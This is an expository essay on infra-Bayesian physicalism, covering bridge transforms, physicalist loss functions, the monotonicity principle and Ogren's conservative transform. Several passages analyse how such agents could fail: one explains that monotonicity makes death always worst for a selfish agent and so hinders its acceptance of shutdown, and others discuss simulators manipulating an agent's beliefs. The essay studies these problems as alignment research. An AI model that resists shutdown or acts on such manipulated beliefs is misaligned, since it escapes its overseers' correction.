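The first objection to the Cartesian agent was that it needs long bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel answer that a physicalist hypothesis needs none, because it describes the world in whatever terms suit physics and the agent finds its experiences by applying the same transform to every hypothesis. The true hypothesis then avoids the penalty for b bits of bridge rules, and they conclude that the agent should learn faster, though they do not prove this. If correlating the agent's code with physics takes c bits, the saving is only b − c.

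Kosoy and Appel also answer the towel-over-the-camera problem with an argument. A rival hypothesis could refer to what happens when G receives black pixels as input, instead of describing the camera physically. They estimate that this adds about as many bits to the hypothesis as the agent's source code contains. If the code is 10,000 bits long, the rival hypothesis starts with about 2^(−10,000) of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, compared with 1/1024 for the Cartesian agent in the earlier example.

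This protection is weaker for agents with shorter code. It also disappears if the prior measures description length relative to G, because hypotheses can then refer to the agent without adding to their description length. Kosoy and Appel suggest such a prior for a different purpose, which is to make Cartesian and physicalist reasoning roughly equivalent. The reply to the towel example therefore depends on the prior as well as on the bridge transform.

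The answer about the agent's own existence is better supported, because it follows almost directly from the formula for the policy loss. A physicalist hypothesis can include worlds that never run G. The agent's policy makes no difference in those worlds, so they add the same amount to the loss of every policy. Suppose two theories start with equal weight, and the agent exists with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The consequences of its policy then count nine times as heavily under the first theory. The agent therefore acts as if its existence were evidence for that theory, just as people treat their own existence as evidence for evolution. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes this as optimizing mainly for the hypotheses under which the agent has influence.

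This could favour worlds so vast that they run G on every possible history. Kosoy and Appel argue that such hypotheses usually have little effect on the agent's choice, because everything happens in these worlds whatever the agent does. There are exceptions, such as a loss function that depends only on the agent's actions, not its observations, but they consider these contrived.

The fair counterfactual does not rule out attacks by simulators, because simulators who run G from its first step give it a history without gaps. The agent's policy then applies to both the simulated copy and the real one, and the agent has to weigh the consequences in both universes.

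The simulators lose only the advantage they got from simpler bridge rules. If 90 of the 100 bits in the earlier example came from bridge rules and 10 from simpler laws of physics, removing the bridge rules would still leave the simulation hypothesis 2^10, or about 1,000, times as probable as the truth. The advantage would be larger if the simulators' laws were even simpler.

But the gap may be small enough for a different defence. Kosoy and Appel suggest consensus algorithms, which would act only where all the reasonably probable hypotheses agree. A Cartesian agent would have to consider too many hypotheses for this to work, but with a gap of 10 bits, a physicalist agent would need to consider only those with at least about a thousandth of the highest weight. Kosoy and Appel have not proved that this defence would work for a physicalist agent, or shown how small the gap would be in practice.

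## Loss functions defined over computations

The formula for the policy loss takes the loss function L as given. A Cartesian agent's loss depends only on its destiny, so the agent can care only about its own actions and observations. People also care about things they never see. As Kosoy pointed out to Filan, someone can care about the suffering of a stranger, and an AI built to make paperclips would aim to make more of them whether or not it could observe them. A physicalist agent needs a loss function that can express such goals and still makes sense when the agent revises its beliefs about physics.

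### Goals that depend on a theory

An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects and states it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011) observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that an agent's goal may no longer have a clear meaning after the agent replaces its ontology, and called this an *ontological crisis*. For example, suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can't work out how well it is meeting that goal.

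De Blanc's remedy was to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old goal. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells, and then discovers that there are five. A search for the translation that best preserved the model's structure matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent should still stand at the right-hand end. The translation split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. De Blanc considered the method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models.

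Kosoy and Appel consider a similar remedy, in which each hypothesis comes with a map from its physical states Φ to a fixed set of states described in terms of, say, paperclips. They reject it because the map would be another bridge rule. Simulators could again exploit it, by writing a picture of our paperclips wherever in their universe the map would be shortest. The towel problem would also return, because once a hypothesis contains instructions for finding paperclips, it takes few extra bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

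These objections apply less directly to de Blanc's method, which computes the translation from the two models by a fixed rule, so a hypothesis needs no bits to specify the translation. But a hypothesis could still refer to the result in few bits, and simulators could still build a world whose small-scale structure matched the old model.

Another option is to assign each sequence of observations the average loss of the worlds that could have produced it. This preserves the agent's expected loss but hides its regret. Suppose a donor must choose between two charities, knowing that one saves a life and the other does nothing, but will never learn which is which. If a wasted donation has a loss of 1, the average loss is ½ for either choice, so the donor seems to have no regret. But a donor who knew which charity saves a life would have a loss of 0, so the real regret is ½ on average. *Reinforcement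 learning with imperceptible rewards* uses an example of this kind to argue that a theory of learning has to deal with the unobserved loss itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that a goal that is simple in its original terms may become complicated when rewritten in terms of observations.

### Value as a property of programs

Kosoy and Appel attach value to which programs the world runs and what those programs output. All hypotheses share Γ, whatever their physics, so the loss can be a function L(y, α) of the computational universe y and the manifest facts α. This loss does not need to be translated when the physics changes.

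In examples Kosoy gave Filan, a selfish agent might want the world to run its own code on an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food. A more generous agent might want the world to run programs that represent other people enjoying the same things, or a program that represents a whole society and the interactions within it.

A selfish goal depends on who has it, so Kosoy and Appel let the loss function L take the agent's source code G as a further input. "Maximize my own happiness" can then refer to a different program for each agent, while "maximize Alice's happiness" always refers to the same one. Kosoy and Appel also require that L never increase when more computational facts become manifest, which limits how they can define L.

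### A selfish agent

A selfish agent starts with an ordinary Cartesian loss L(d) for each destiny d. Definition 3.1 turns this into a function of y and α. Let X_yα be the set of *experienced histories*. Each member ha consists of a history h that has no gaps or false reports from the agent's computer, followed by an action a that G outputs on h throughout α. The physicalist loss is then

L_phys(y, α) = min max L(d),

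where the maximum is over the destinies d that begin with ha, and the minimum is over the histories ha in X_yα. In words, the agent assumes the worst possible ending for each history it has experienced, and then takes the best of the results.

For example, suppose a single world contains both the red and green rooms, and the agent always raises its left hand, for a loss of 0.2 in the red room and 0.9 in the green one. The world then contains two copies of the agent with complete lives, and the loss is the smaller number, 0.2. If the world instead stops running G at the door, before G has seen either colour, all four combinations of colour and hand are still possible, and the loss is that of the worst one, 0.9.

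X_yα also contains the earlier stages of every experienced history. These never lower the result, because a shorter history has more possible endings, and the worst of them is at least as bad. If there is only one copy and it lives to the horizon, L_phys is therefore just the Cartesian loss of its destiny. (The formula gives no value for a world that never runs G at all. The natural choice is the loss of the worst destiny.)

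Kosoy and Appel's restriction rules out averaging the loss over the copies, though many people would find that more natural. If a world that ran G only in the red room started running it in the green room too, the average loss would rise from 0.2 to 0.55 even though more facts had become manifest. Kosoy and Appel describe the details of Definition 3.1 as somewhat arbitrary, and other formulas would also satisfy the restriction.

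### States that the agent does not observe

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to protect people in Africa from malaria. Alice may never see the result. To express Alice's goal, Kosoy and Appel's Definition 3.2 adds three things to the selfish agent's loss function:

- a set S of states, such as whether a certain person is ill;
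- a rule E that gives the observation for each state;
- a program T that computes the next state from the current state, the agent's action and a choice by "nature", which stands for whatever the other two leave open.

The loss L now applies to complete sequences of states, actions and observations. A history is *admissible* if the agent has experienced the visible part of it, E gives every observation in it, and T outputs each new state throughout α. As before, the formula takes the worst ending of each admissible history, then the best of those results.

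The last condition means that the world must run the transition rule T as well as the agent. Suppose Alice receives the same receipt whatever happens, and T outputs "recovers" if she donates. The loss is 0 if the patient recovers and 1 if the patient dies. If the world runs T on the patient's illness and Alice's donation, the history in which the patient recovers is admissible, and the loss is 0. If the world runs Alice's code but not T, the history stops before the outcome, and the loss is 1 because the worst ending is the patient's death.

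T is part of the definition of what the agent values, not a claim about physical reality, so Alice can keep the same loss function after learning that the body works differently from T. In that case, the world may turn out not to run T.

Definition 3.2 has trouble with goals that outlast the agent. In another example from *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a bodyguard robot can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. A history is admissible only if the agent has experienced its visible part, so no admissible history extends beyond the robot's destruction. In the worst ending the person dies too, so the robot gets no credit for the rescue. Kosoy and Appel mention a second version in which T does not take the agent's action as an input, and the agent influences the states only because the outputs of G and T are correlated. This version seems to handle the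 bodyguard better, since the sequence of states could continue after the world stopped running G.

Neither version requires that the agent can find out how well it is doing. The earlier Cartesian treatment allowed only rewards that the agent could estimate through some experiment, and used this restriction to prove a bound on regret. Kosoy and Appel let the agent care about a wider range of things, but they have no corresponding guarantee that it will learn to bring those things about.

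### Gliders in the Game of Life

Some goals don't refer to the agent. For example, an agent might want gliders to exist in Conway's Game of Life, a grid-based *cellular automaton*. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Definition 3.3 covers this goal and any other goal about a cellular automaton.

In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Its state two steps later depends on a 5-by-5 square of cells, and its state t steps later depends on a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells. For each t, Kosoy and Appel include a program T_t that takes the states of such a square and outputs the state of its central cell t steps later.

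An admissible history is now a finite region C of the grid's space and time, with a state for every cell in it, that meets two conditions:

- the region is *past-closed*, meaning that if it contains a cell at some time, it also contains every earlier cell on which that cell's state depends;
- throughout α, the programs T_t output the states that the region assigns to its later cells.

For example, to establish that a certain 5-by-5 patch contains a glider after four steps, the region must include that patch, a 7-by-7 square one step earlier, and so on back to a 13-by-13 square at the start, for a total of 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 + 169 = 445 cells. The first condition prevents the agent from taking credit for a glider that appears from nowhere.

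The loss is again the lowest value over admissible regions, where each region's value is the highest loss among its completions. A completion can fill the cells outside the region with any states, even ones that break the rules of the game. Suppose the loss is 0 if there is a glider after four steps and 1 otherwise. If the world computes only the first three steps, the loss is 1 even if the rules imply a glider on the fourth, because some completions have no glider there. The agent treats the glider as existing only if something in the world depends on the computation that produces it.

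This definition can overcount gliders, a problem that Kosoy and Appel do not discuss. The programs T_t take only the states of cells as inputs, not their positions. If the world runs the 445-cell region once, one can place a second copy of that region far away on the same infinite grid, and both conditions still hold, because every program receives an input on which the world already runs it. The same is true of any number of copies, so if the loss is 1/(1 + n) for n gliders, computing a single glider is enough to bring the loss arbitrarily close to 0.

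The number of identical copies makes no difference in the framework, so this is not just a result of the notation. An agent that wanted many gliders would need a goal that the copies could not satisfy, perhaps one about gliders close enough together to affect the same cell. Some program would then have to take several gliders as part of a single input.

### Diamonds and the choice of a theory

Defining a goal about real objects requires a theory of physics in place of the automaton's rules. For an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, one could choose classical physics and define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, or choose non-relativistic quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. The agent then wants the world to run the program that simulates the chosen theory, from initial conditions that lead to a lot of diamond. Knightian uncertainty can cover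 whatever the theory leaves open.

The construction assumes that a definition of diamond picks out one theory. Kosoy and Appel think two definitions might agree in our universe and differ in others, and compare this to Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a liquid that seems like water has a different chemical composition. They think neither definition is the right one, so the designer has to choose.

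If the agent later discovers that the world consists of quantum fields, its loss function remains well defined, so it avoids de Blanc's crisis. It is less clear whether the diamonds around it still count. If the designer chose classical physics, a diamond in the ground counts only if the agent's hypothesis about the quantum fields correlates them with the outputs of the classical program. Otherwise the world may not be running the program, as in the earlier case where every calculator was in effect stuck. Classical physics is also only approximately true, so a program that computed positions to many decimal places would often disagree with the real positions.

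Kosoy and Appel allow for this when they say that the computations a hypothesis makes manifest may or may not include those relevant to diamond. The translation now happens in the agent's beliefs about programs instead of in the loss function. That is an improvement if a simplicity prior favours the right correlations, but nobody has shown that it does.

The definitions so far leave open how to handle a stochastic theory, which gives only probabilities for what happens next. They count a history as admissible if a program outputs its next state, but a stochastic theory has no single next state to output. One could treat chance as a choice by nature, as in Definition 3.2, but this would discard the probabilities. A process that forms diamond one time in a thousand would then be treated the same as one that almost always does.

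### When a simulation is as good as the real thing

An agent with such a loss function does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan described a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical universe, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that the loss function could not really distinguish them. Such an agent also could not want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum.

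Kosoy acknowledged that one could find this objectionable, but also called it liberating, because people would not have to care less about trees and happy people if they learned that the universe was a simulation. The result is less appealing for diamonds. If simulated diamonds took fewer resources to make than real ones, the agent would have reason to build computers instead, which would not help a designer who wanted diamonds for cutting tools.

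The same indifference may be an advantage for people. An AI that simulated someone's suffering in enough detail to predict what that person would do might cause real suffering, a danger known as *mindcrime*. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a physicalist agent takes this into account by default, because a computation in its own mind counts as much as one in a human brain. It could narrow down the result with rules of thumb instead of running the full computation. But the agent must be able to prefer that a program not run, and the 2021 restriction on loss functions prevents this.

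### What it means for two agents to want the same thing

Cartesian loss functions are hard to compare. If a robot has a camera and two arms, and its user has eyes and a keyboard, their loss functions apply to different kinds of destiny. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that there is no natural joint prior over all the observations that different agents might make, so one can't say in general what it means for their preferences to be aligned. Physicalist loss functions all apply to the same pairs (y, α), provided that the agents consider the same set of programs. Two agents want the same thing if their loss functions are equal. (One could also allow one function to be a positive multiple of the other, since both would then rank every policy in the same order.)

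This definition sensibly gives two selfish agents different loss functions, even though they may use the same formula. If Alice and a robot are both selfish, Alice's loss depends on where the world runs Alice's code, and the robot's loss depends on where the world runs the robot's code. To make the robot share Alice's goal, one would replace the robot's code in the formula with Alice's. Kosoy and Appel expect that defining all loss functions on the same domain will make it easier to transfer one from a user to an AI with different actions and observations.

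Such a transfer would probably leave the AI uncertain about the user's loss function, and the 2021 framework cannot represent that uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel suggest adding the loss function to each hypothesis as another variable, but do not know how the bridge transform should treat it.

Kosoy and Appel also suggest that human preferences may not be very different from a desire for diamonds. Most of what people value involves other people and their relationships, so the brain may contain an implicit "theory of people" that could serve the same purpose as the theory of physics. They present this only as something one can imagine, and do not say what the theory would contain. It would probably have to be stochastic, since people are hard to predict, so it would face the problem they left open for diamonds.

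## The monotonicity principle and the transform that removes it

Kosoy and Appel's *monotonicity principle* requires that an agent's loss never rise when more computational facts become manifest. It has some repugnant consequences, and they accepted it in 2021 only because the bridge transform seemed to leave them little choice.

### Where the principle comes from

The original transform never rules out that more programs are running, so an agent that evaluates its loss at the worst case must consider, for each possible world, every version of that world in which more programs are running.

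For any loss function L, let

L^max(y, α) = max L(y, α′), taken over the sets α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

L^max satisfies the monotonicity principle whether or not L does, because a smaller α leaves fewer sets to take the maximum over. By Proposition 3.1, if a belief Λ over pairs (y, α) comes from the original transform, then

Λ(L) = Λ(L^max).

The left side can't be larger, because L never exceeds L^max. To see that it can't be smaller, take the contribution in Λ with the highest expected value of L^max, and move the mass on each pair (y, α) to the pair (y, α′) where L reaches its maximum. The result is still in Λ by Proposition 2.4, and its expected value of L equals the original contribution's expected value of L^max.

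An agent whose loss function violates the principle thus gets the same worst-case losses as an agent with the nearest loss function that obeys it. Kosoy and Appel concluded that they might as well require all loss functions to obey the principle.

This argument still works after the agent supposes that it follows a policy, provided the agent uses the naive counterfactual, which restricts only y. The argument has a gap under the fair counterfactual, because making more facts manifest can turn a false memory into a real one. The policy then applies to that memory, and applying it may exclude the pair that receives the mass in the proof. Kosoy and Appel nevertheless imposed the principle on every loss function.

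### The red room and the green room

Kosoy explained the principle to a reader with a version of the two-room example. A selfish agent without memory can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The world may run the agent's code on "red", on "green", on both or on neither. (Kosoy ignored the cases in which the two programs are entangled.) The principle then requires

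L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

The agent may prefer either room to the other, but no outcome can be worse for it than running in neither room, or better than running in both.

Suppose the agent would rather not exist than be in the green room. The following example uses illustrative losses to show the effect of Proposition 3.1.

| Where the world runs the agent | Intended loss L | Effective loss L^max |
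|---|---|---|
| neither room | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| red room only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| green room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| both rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent now has no reason to prefer nonexistence to the green room, since both have an effective loss of 0.9. No matter how little evidence there is of a green room, the transform allows for the possibility that the world runs the agent in one somewhere, and the agent assumes the worst case.

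For a selfish agent, then, death is always the worst outcome (or tied for the worst), and an additional copy of the agent never makes things worse, whatever that copy experiences. Kosoy and Appel note that this would make it harder to get such an agent to accept shutdown. An unselfish agent would regard the destruction of everything it cares about the way a selfish agent regards death, and could never object to the creation of another world causally disconnected from this one. These comparisons hold the outputs of programs fixed, but Kosoy thinks letting them vary makes no qualitative difference.

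People don't seem to have such preferences. Most can imagine a life worse than death, or a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it did not exist.

### Torture and ice cream

A critic's post, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, argues that the problem also arises outside physicalism. Its only assumption beyond worst-case reasoning is that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person grows more slowly than the number of copies. Many people share this intuition, and the earlier case of a computer that calculates everything twice supports it.

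Suppose an agent can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it assumes that quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this person undergoing the same torture. If the badness of n copies is ln(1 + n), the first copy adds about 0.69, but one more after a million others adds only about a millionth. Hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream would be good, so the agent assumes there are none, and the ice cream outweighs the torture.

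The critic points out that an ordinary Bayesian could also believe in a huge universe with many copies of everything. But the Bayesian would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so it would still refuse.

Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesianism in general does not require this, but physicalism included the assumption so that the transform would behave well when an agent refines its description of the world. Kosoy conjectured that this behaviour matters for learning, but did not know whether it was necessary.

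This diagnosis seems right. Proposition 3.1 also depends on the possibility of hidden computations, and identical copies add nothing in Kosoy and Appel's framework, which is the extreme case of the critic's assumption. The critic observes that counting every copy in full would avoid the problem, but this would require rebuilding the framework.

### Living with the principle

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses in 2021. They found it most plausible that a perfect physicalist must obey the principle but that people are not perfect physicalists. Evolution did not require people to be, and for centuries people thought human minds were metaphysically special. People might then need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. Such a theory could, for example, predict which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

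They also considered that the formalism might be wrong. They further suggested that an agent can never be certain what death is like, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death need not be the worst case, and a preference for death over suffering may partly reflect beliefs about what comes after it. The last and least plausible response was to accept the consequences.

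In a review about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every known solution required biting "a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy still considered the framework the best guess about naturalized induction.

Kosoy later built on the idea that people may be Cartesian agents to propose *transcartesian* agents. Such an AI regards its user as special, but not itself. Each hypothesis includes a map from physical states to the user's history of actions and observations, and the AI's loss can depend on that history without obeying the monotonicity principle. The map is a bridge rule, so the AI could again come to believe that it is in a simulation. Kosoy argues that this would not be a failure of alignment, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. This argument makes disagreement between the AI and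 its user less worrying, but it does not address the possibility that both are wrong.

Kosoy and Appel also asked how much harm the principle would do in practice. They imagined an AI that learns a user's loss function over a cellular automaton and pursues the version of it that their definition produces. They expected the result to be nearly optimal for the user in all probable scenarios. The AI could choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but it would face only those options if something had already gone badly wrong. It could also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. It would usually have no incentive to do so, but an AI seeking a compromise between several users might give each a separate world, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob.

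They cautioned that they could easily have missed other failures. The critic objects more strongly to the related argument that such an AI would create little suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness. The torture case supports this objection because the suffering in it is a means to something good.

### Hypotheses about what is running

Kosoy later posted a modification that removes the principle, and Marcus Ogren set it out with proofs in April 2025, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. It starts by changing what counts as a hypothesis. A *computationalist hypothesis* is an ultracontribution Λ on the set of pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions:

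- supp Λ ⊆ elΓ;
- for every function s from Γ to Γ, χ_elΓ (s × id_{2^Γ})_* Λ ⊆ Λ.

The first is the bridge transform's support condition. The second uses the transform's substitution, but what remains after the deletion must belong to Λ itself.

In Ogren's example, Γ is {1, 2, 3}. If Λ contains the point mass on (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also contain the point masses on (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). But it can contain the point mass on (1, {1}) without allowing for 2 or 3. So the agent must not be confident about an output that nothing computes.

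Every belief that comes from the original transform meets both conditions, but so do some other beliefs. For example, a belief might allow the product of 47 and 83 to be either 3,901 or 3,911, with α always containing both. This belief meets both conditions, and under it the multiplication is definitely not running. The original transform cannot produce this belief, because it would also have to allow the pair in which the product is 3,901 and α contains only 3,901.

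### The conservative bridge transform

People still need a way to get from physics to such hypotheses. Ogren's Definition 5 constructs the *conservative bridge transform* CBr(Θ) from the original one, which is now called the liberal bridge transform:

1. Apply the original transform, and keep only the maximal contributions in Br(Θ). A contribution is maximal if one can't add mass to it, or move its mass to larger sets α, without leaving Br(Θ).
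2. Add every contribution that results from changing y in a maximal contribution by some rule s and deleting the mass that falls outside α.
3. Take the closed convex hull, which adds all mixtures and their limits.
4. Add every contribution that is nowhere larger than one already included.

The first step removes the one-sidedness by discarding the versions of a world that run more programs than they must. The second step is needed because changing y in a maximal contribution may give a non-maximal one, which the new definition of a hypothesis requires us to include. The last two steps make the result an ultracontribution. The fourth step removes mass but never shrinks α, so it doesn't bring back the discarded possibilities.

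Kosoy describes the transform as assuming that a program doesn't run unless Θ contains a reason why it must. The calculators from earlier sections illustrate the difference. The figures below are the probabilities that the multiplication runs, counting only contributions with a total mass of 1.

| Calculator | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 1 | 1 |
| wrong one time in ten | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 |
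| stuck at 3,901 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

In the middle case, the two distributions overlap by 0.2, which is the highest probability that the program is unrealized under the liberal transform and the exact probability under the conservative transform. Similarly, the program with a faint physical trace runs with probability exactly 0.3 under the conservative transform, rather than at least 0.3. This agrees with Kosoy's description to Filan, which was too strong for the original transform.

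With the conservative transform, the agent that hates the green room can act on its preference. If a hypothesis contains no trace of the agent in either room, the transform implies that the agent runs in neither, so the loss is the intended 0.5 instead of 0.9.

The agent's other beliefs stay the same. Every contribution in CBr(Θ) also belongs to Br(Θ). Dropping α still gives back exactly Θ, because every contribution in Br(Θ) lies below some maximal one.

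### What the new definitions guarantee

Ogren proves that forgetting the physical states in CBr(Θ) always leaves a computationalist hypothesis, and that every computationalist hypothesis can be obtained this way. The proof of the second result starts with any computationalist hypothesis Λ and treats its manifest facts as the physical states. In Br(Λ), the new set of manifest facts must be a subset of the old set α, since otherwise a substitution could move y outside α, which Λ does not allow. The maximal contributions are those in which the two sets are equal, so the conservative transform gives back Λ. The liberal transform would also add all the smaller sets.

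According to Ogren's Proposition 4, a program whose output decides whether another program runs must be at least partially realized. Suppose a machine runs program Q if and only if program P outputs 0. If α contained both a universe in which P outputs 0 and one in which it doesn't, the second condition would let y be either of them with the same α. But α determines whether Q runs, so one of those two choices of y would break the machine's rule. So α must determine whether P outputs 0. If P has only two possible outputs, it is fully realized. If it has three or more, it may be only partially realized, like the program whose lamp lights up for every output except 0.

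Logically equivalent programs also either both run or both do not. If a hypothesis never allows P and Q to have different outputs, no α can contain a universe in which their outputs differ, so P's output is fixed throughout α exactly when Q's is.

Intersections, convex hulls and mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses. Kosoy says that hypotheses in the original framework lacked this property for hulls and intersections. Ogren counts the property as weak evidence that the new concept is natural. It also lets an agent average over its prior as before and be sure that the result is still a legitimate belief.

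### The cost of ruling programs out

Kosoy and Appel considered a very similar repair in 2021, which was to take the hull of the maximal points. They called it a "cheap way" to avoid monotonicity, but rejected it because it would spoil the transform's orderly behaviour under refinement. The conservative transform adds the substitution step and a better account of what a hypothesis is, but it has the same problem.

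Ogren's counterexample has one physical state, x. A wide belief contains every contribution on the pairs (1, x) and (2, x), while a narrower belief contains only those on (1, x).

| Belief | Pairs (y, α) under the liberal transform | Pairs (y, α) under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| wide | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| narrow | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

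Narrowing the belief removes three of the four possibilities under the liberal transform, but under the conservative transform it yields (1, {1}), which the wide belief had excluded. Ogren interprets the wide belief under the liberal transform as allowing every combination of computation and physics. Under the conservative transform, the same belief becomes a confident claim that computation and physics are unconnected.

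Adding physical detail to a hypothesis can cause a similar reversal. In the earlier example of a working chip behind a stuck display, the conservative transform implies that the multiplication isn't running until the hypothesis describes the chip. Kosoy and Appel made the original transform one-sided to prevent this.

An agent can still express ignorance about whether a program runs. It can take the convex hull of one hypothesis under which the program runs and another under which it doesn't, and the result is a computationalist hypothesis. But this ignorance now has to be put into the hypothesis explicitly, whereas the liberal transform added it automatically. The repair therefore makes monotonicity optional. An agent whose hypotheses leave open the possibility that quarks are full of torture will still choose the ice cream. Whether an agent behaves well will depend on its prior, which nobody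 has yet specified.

Kosoy and Appel expected that losing orderly refinement would interfere with learning, but nobody has shown whether it does. Kosoy also thinks the monotonicity principle reflects something true about learning even in the new framework, because an agent can't confidently learn that a program is not running.

### What has to be redone

The repair makes the 2021 discussion of the monotonicity principle obsolete and removes the principle's restriction on loss functions. A selfish agent no longer has to judge a world by the best-off copy of itself and could instead average over its copies. An agent can also want a particular program not to run, which is necessary for avoiding mindcrime.

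The physicalist hypotheses, the two counterfactuals and the formula for the policy loss stay the same except that CBr replaces Br. But the two refinement results fail for CBr, and Ogren does not prove counterparts of the continuity theorem or of the rule that labelling hypotheses before pooling them makes no difference. Kosoy and Appel's proofs that ordinary Cartesian agents are a special case also concern the original transform and the best-off-copy loss. Several proofs in the application to quantum mechanics rely on monotonicity, and Ogren lists a non-monotonic treatment of quantum mechanics as a direction for research.

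## Recovering the ordinary agent-environment model

A chess program that receives its opponent's moves and returns its own is close to a true Cartesian agent, because almost nothing else in the world affects its choices. The Cartesian model works well for such a program, so a theory meant to replace it should give each of the program's policies the same expected loss as the Cartesian model does. Kosoy and Appel treat this as an important check on their framework. They translate a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one, apply the bridge transform, and compare the losses.

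### Translating an environment

The Cartesian hypotheses here are *laws*. A law W takes a policy π and gives an ultracontribution W(π) over destinies. The simplest laws come from a single environment. For these, W(π) contains the distribution over destinies that results when π interacts with that environment, and everything smaller than that distribution. A *causal law* comes from a set of environments, such as all those where going left leads to observation 0 with probability between 0.8 and 0.9.

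The translation has three parts:

- R contains only the agent's code G, run on each history, so a computational universe assigns an action to every history and Γ is the set of policies;
- Φ is the set of destinies;
- the joint belief is Θ_W = ⊤_Γ ⋉ W.

Here ⊤_Γ is complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy, and ⋉ combines it with W, which assigns each policy a belief about the destiny. The agent knows how the environment would respond to any policy but assumes nothing about which policy it will follow.

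Suppose the agent goes left or right, observes 0 or 1, and then goes left or right again. A policy specifies a move for each of five histories: the empty one and the four combinations of a first move and an observation. There are therefore 2^5 = 32 policies, and there are 8 destinies. If the destiny is "left, 0, right", the policy must output "left" on the empty history and "right" after "left, 0". Its other three outputs can be either move, so 2^3 = 8 policies agree with this destiny.

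By Proposition 2.7, the manifest facts α can't include any other policy. If α contains all eight policies, G has a constant output on exactly the two histories that occurred. The world then runs the agent on the experiences it had and doesn't have to run it on any others.

Proposition 2.7 only limits α, however, and in the earlier example of a faint physical trace the transform did not allow α to be as large as that limit. Proposition 4.1 shows that it does for causal laws:

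Br(Θ_W) = [⊤_Γ ⋉ W ⋉ Q^(−1)]↓.

Q^(−1)(d) is the set of policies that could produce the destiny d. The arrow adds every contribution that results from removing mass or shrinking α.

### One weight for each destiny

The proof depends on a property of environments that the small case illustrates. Suppose the agent observes 0 with probability 0.9 after going left and 0.2 after going right. One can then weight each destiny by the probability of its observation after its first move.

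| Destinies | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| left, 0, then either move | 0.9 |
| left, 1, then either move | 0.1 |
| right, 0, then either move | 0.2 |
| right, 1, then either move | 0.8 |

The eight weights add up to 4, so they are not a probability distribution. But each policy can produce only two of the destinies, one for each observation, and the weights of those two add up to 1. Kosoy and Appel call a set of weights a *polycontribution* if, for every policy, the weights of the destinies it can produce add up to at most 1. The rule that assigns those weights to each policy is a *polycontribution kernel*. Every environment is a rule of this kind, and a causal law is built from a set of them.

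A destiny therefore has the same probability under every policy that could produce it. A predictor can break this rule. For example, if going left led to 0 only for agents that would go right after seeing 1, then "left, 0, right" would have probability 1 under some of the eight policies that could produce it and 0 under the rest.

An example shows why this matters for the transform. One policy goes left, then goes right after 0 and left after 1. It produces "left, 0, right" with probability 0.9 and "left, 1, left" with probability 0.1. We pair each destiny with the set of all eight policies that agree with it. A substitution s then replaces the policy with one that goes left and then always right. The new policy also agrees with the first destiny, which keeps its mass of 0.9, the probability the environment gives it under the new policy. The new policy could not produce the second destiny,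 so the transform deletes the remaining 0.1. The result is smaller than a member of Θ_W, so it also belongs to Θ_W. The same reasoning works for every other replacement. With the predictor, a substitution could leave mass on a destiny that has probability 0 under the new policy, and the contribution would fail this membership test.

### Equal losses

Corollary 4.3 compares the two theories' losses. Let L be a Cartesian loss and L_phys the selfish loss that Definition 3.1 builds from it. If W never predicts that the agent's computer will give a false report, then for every policy π

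(pr_elΓ Br(Θ_W) ∩ ⊤_C)(L_phys) = W(π)(L), with C = C^π_fair.

The right side is the worst-case expected loss that a Cartesian agent would calculate. In the small case, suppose "left, 0, right" has a loss of 0.2 and "left, 1, left" has a loss of 0.7. The Cartesian loss of the policy above is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25.

The physicalist agent starts with 32 possible computational universes, and the fair counterfactual leaves only four. In all four, G goes left and then follows the policy after either observation. They differ only in what G would do after going right, which never happens, so each gives a loss of 0.25.

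In longer games, the counterfactual can allow universes in which G departs from π on more distant histories. Kosoy shows that these can't raise the loss. Only destinies that π could produce remain, and none has more mass than the environments in W could give it under π. Missing mass adds no loss. The Cartesian loss is therefore an upper limit, and the universe in which G follows π everywhere reaches it.

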